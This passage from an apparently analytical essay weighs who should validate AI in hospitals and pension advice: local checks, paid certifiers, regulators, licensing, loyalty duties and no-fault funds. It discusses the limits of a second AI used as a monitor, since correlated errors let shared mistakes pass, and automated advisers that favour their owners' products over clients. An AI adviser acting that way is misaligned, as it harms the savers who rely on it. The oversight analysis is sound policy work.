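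A later Michigan study helps explain how such a model can look better than it is. Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model scored 0.87 when they counted its predictions throughout the hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned partly from what doctors did once they already suspected an infection. These results concern an old model, but any hospital that buys a prediction tool should ask when in a patient's care the vendor measured its accuracy.

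Many US hospitals don't check the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, of which 65% used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models, which leaves patients at poorer hospitals with less protection. A federal brief reported higher figures for 2024, about 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Neither survey measured how good the checks were. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that he didn't believe any US health system could properly validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

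Even a capable hospital has too few patients to detect rare failures. If it performs 200 robotic gallbladder removals a year without a bile duct injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is still about 1.5%, five times surgeons' usual rate. Fifty such hospitals could pool results from 10,000 operations a year. A robot as safe as surgeons would then cause about 30 injuries, and one with twice their injury rate would cause about 60, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Local checks are more useful for common problems, such as a camera that the software can't handle.

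A pension plan can likewise test software on simulated savers who resemble its own members, but its trustees may not employ anyone who can assess a model. A saver who consults a chatbot on their own has no pension plan to check it for them.

### Who pays the certifier?

An independent certifier could test a product once for many hospitals. Writing in the medical journal JAMA in January 2024, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. A laboratory could run a company's model on records from several hospitals, report how well it worked for different groups of patients, and help hospitals monitor it after they bought it.

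The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and large technology companies, set out to organise such laboratories. Critics in Congress and elsewhere feared that big companies would judge their smaller competitors. In 2025, senior US health officials rejected a quasi-regulatory role for the coalition.

Under another proposal, the government would license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to set standards for AI developers and audit them. A developer that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early version. Private bodies could probably hire specialists and update their tests faster than a government agency. But if developers choose and pay their verifier, verifiers may compete by being lenient, and a lenient certificate could weaken an injured patient's case.

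The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment with 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this system for a randomly selected group. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

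AI developers could pay into a similar pool. A robot's error rate on recorded images would be easy to measure again, but the suitability of a withdrawal plan would be much harder to remeasure, because honest experts disagree about it. The US rule on certified pension models lacks this safeguard, because the adviser selects the expert.

Certifiers also need access to the product. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise inspections or examine the devices. EU law now requires surprise inspections. The equivalent for AI would be testing the version customers use, without telling the developer when.

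### A public regulator

A regulator doesn't depend on a sale, can demand confidential data, and can keep a product off the market. It is also the only candidate likely to see results from every company. Suppose 50 pension companies use the same model, each produces 200 plans a month, and 2% of the plans are normally unsuitable. Each company has about four bad plans a month, give or take two by chance. If an update raises the rate to 3%, a company will typically see six, which could easily be chance. But the total across all 50 companies rises from about 200 to 300, and chance would normally move it by only about 14.

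Mills argues that the FCA needs its own AI tools to monitor outcomes across firms because of hidden patterns like this one. He thinks the FCA's AI should go no further than the approver level, so that human supervisors still make the important decisions.

The usual objection to having regulators validate AI is that they are too slow. Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, acknowledges in the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. Regulators also rarely pay when they are wrong, and UK law protects the FCA from most claims for damages. But regulators don't have to run every test themselves. They can specify what firms must measure, inspect a sample and publish the results. Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab learn to assess models without relying on what firms or suppliers say about them, but says it should not become a certifier.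 The FCA would then not have to defend a certificate that the next update made obsolete, but savers would still have no independent verdict on a particular product.

### A second AI system

Another AI could examine every withdrawal plan or every image from a surgical robot's camera, which no human could do. It doesn't get tired, and it can flag a decision before the machine acts on it.

A second AI system used to check the first may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

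Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 pension plans, and a second AI that checks the plans misses 5% of the errors it wouldn't make itself. If it wouldn't make any of the 100 itself, it misses 5. If 40 come from something both AIs learned wrongly, such as an outdated tax rule, it misses those 40 and 3 of the other 60, for a total of 43.

A simpler checker may therefore be better than another large model. A short program can block any withdrawal above a fixed limit, and it won't contain the same error about tax. In the rabbit experiment, a basic safeguard on the robot's joints stopped the arm. The owner can also plant known errors to measure what the checker misses, as is done with human reviewers. But a checker loses nothing when it is wrong, so a person or company still has to answer for relying on it.

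### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025 whether it was time to license AI that practises medicine. A licensed system might have to pass an exam, work under supervision for a period, stay within a defined scope and face a board that could suspend it. The FDA's proposed competency assessment could serve as the exam, and Utah's staged prescribing pilots already resemble the supervised period. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI prescribe drugs if both the FDA and the state had authorised it.

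An exam is weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a doctor. Examiners ask a new surgeon a few hundred questions and infer that someone who answers them well can handle related problems. An AI may answer the same questions perfectly and then fail on a slightly unusual image. The AI may also change with an update, while a surgeon's knowledge doesn't change overnight.

A licence could deal with updates by covering one version for a limited time. Suspension would work better for machines than for people, because suspending a program removes its fault from every hospital, while suspending one careless surgeon does nothing about others with the same habit. Hospitals would need enough surgeons who could still operate without the program.

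### A duty of loyalty for consumer agents

Automated financial advisers can also have conflicts of interest. In *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, Feng, Li and Liu (2025) list ways in which an automated service can earn more from worse advice, such as favouring its owner's funds or taking payments for routing trades. Their five principles for AI financial planning include fiduciary duty and auditability. Human advisers set a low standard for comparison. The paper cites Canadian research in which advisers' own preferences explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age or attitude to risk did. The portfolios cost about 1.5 percentage points a year more than comparable funds, or £4,500 on £300,000.

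Legal scholars have debated a similar duty for technology companies. Khan and Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Investment advisers have shareholders too, but the law still makes them put clients first, so the conflict is manageable when clients pay for the service. It is much harder to manage when advertisers or pension providers seeking customers pay instead.

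Loyalty is also fairly easy to test by varying only the payments the company receives, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The law would have to place the duty on the company behind the agent and require it to be competent as well as loyal.

### No-fault funds and developer liability

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care, partly because patients will struggle to prove who was careless. New Zealand already has such a scheme for treatment injuries. Patients don't have to prove fault, but in return they generally can't sue for compensatory damages.

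A fund for surgical robots could charge a levy on each operation. If a robot causes 3 serious injuries per 1,000 operations and the average payment is £500,000, the levy has to be £1,500. Basing the levy on each robot's record would keep makers from becoming careless, which critics worry would happen if everyone paid the same. A maker that reduced its injury rate to 1 in 1,000 would pay only £500. The fund would also be a useful validator because it would collect injury reports from every hospital.

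A pension fund of this type would be much harder to run because it would have to investigate each retiree's advice to determine whether a loss came from a bad plan or bad luck. That would bring back much of the dispute over fault.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead put more liability on developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. A patient operated on by a robot could well count as a third party. A retiree who asks a chatbot for a withdrawal plan might not be covered, because the retiree is the chatbot's user and advice may not count as an action.

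### The Mills Review's plan and the FCA's response

Mills recommends that the FCA review general-purpose chatbots within three to six months of his July 2026 report. The review would examine how people use them for pensions, savings and debt, and how existing law applies to advice that emerges gradually in a conversation. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to widen the regulatory perimeter, or do neither. Mills also wants the FCA to have stronger powers, including over critical suppliers and over specific activities of companies it doesn't fully authorise.

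Firms mostly welcomed the proposals, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. They would gain from a wider perimeter, but savers might not if chatbot companies responded by refusing to discuss pensions. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says people can't get equivalent features from their own banks. A rule aimed at one activity, such as recommending a particular pension product for a fee, would be less likely than full authorisation to make chatbot companies avoid the subject.

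Mills proposes a framework for agents that covers data, identity, authority, execution and liability. Suppose a retiree's agent asks a pension provider to raise withdrawals from £1,000 a month to £1,250. The agent first needs secure access to the pension data. The provider has to confirm which agent is asking and whom it represents, then check its authority. If the agent still has permission to act but the retiree has set a limit of £1,100, the provider should refuse to execute the request and keep a record of it. Rules on liability would settle who pays if the provider sends £1,250 anyway, or if the agent stays within the limit but misreads the retiree's instructions.

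Mills considers four ways to develop these standards and prefers building them into Open Finance, the UK's plan to extend the sharing of bank data to other financial products. Firms would then have a practical reason to adopt them. He accepts that agents may spread before the standards are ready, and says a separate protocol for trusted agents could come first or run alongside.

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into existing work. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, promised to work with industry and AI developers on the framework for agents, but the FCA set no deadline. She also said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses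 would be especially valuable in pensions, where they may be the only early sign of errors that have gone unnoticed.

Rusu asked chatbot companies for clear and consistent disclaimers. In an FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated. A disclaimer may correct that belief, but it won't improve the advice or compensate anyone who loses money by following it.

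The FCA is unlikely to push for legislation that goes further than this. Three days after the response, the FCA's head of consumer investments said it would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the new powers Mills recommended. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements.

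In November the FCA set out more specific expectations for AI agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies must assess whether their products give regulated advice, arrange financial products or facilitate payments, and must reassess them as they add functions. An app that only displays pension information could need authorisation once it can move the money, much as a camera robot needs a new review once it can cut. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers.

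### Dividing the work

The last table assigns the checks for two hypothetical systems. One is a robot that clips and cuts ducts in US hospitals. The other is an agent from an authorised UK pension provider that adjusts a retiree's withdrawals each month. "Required" means that current rules mandate the check, though not necessarily a particular test. "Proposed" includes voluntary guidance and ideas that have not yet become rules.

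| Check | Surgical robot | Status | Pension agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for faults before launch | Manufacturer | Required | Pension provider | Required |
| Examine those tests from outside | FDA | Required | Certifier paid from a common pool | Proposed |
| Test on local patients or members | Hospital | Proposed | Provider or trustees, with simulated retirees | Proposed |
| Limit what the machine may do | FDA, through the authorised uses | Required | Retiree sets limits and the provider checks them before each payment | Proposed |
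| Approve steps that are hard to reverse | Surgeon, before each cut | Proposed | Retiree, for example before buying an annuity | Proposed |
| Check every action automatically | Separate safety program | Proposed | Simple program with fixed limits | Proposed |
| Monitor results after launch | Registry that pools hospitals' results | Proposed | Provider, under the Consumer Duty | Required |
| Report failures | Manufacturer and hospital, to the FDA | Required for deaths and serious injuries | Provider, to the FCA | Required for serious failures, proposed for near misses |
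| Look for patterns across institutions | FDA, with the registry's data | Proposed | FCA, with its own AI tools | Proposed |
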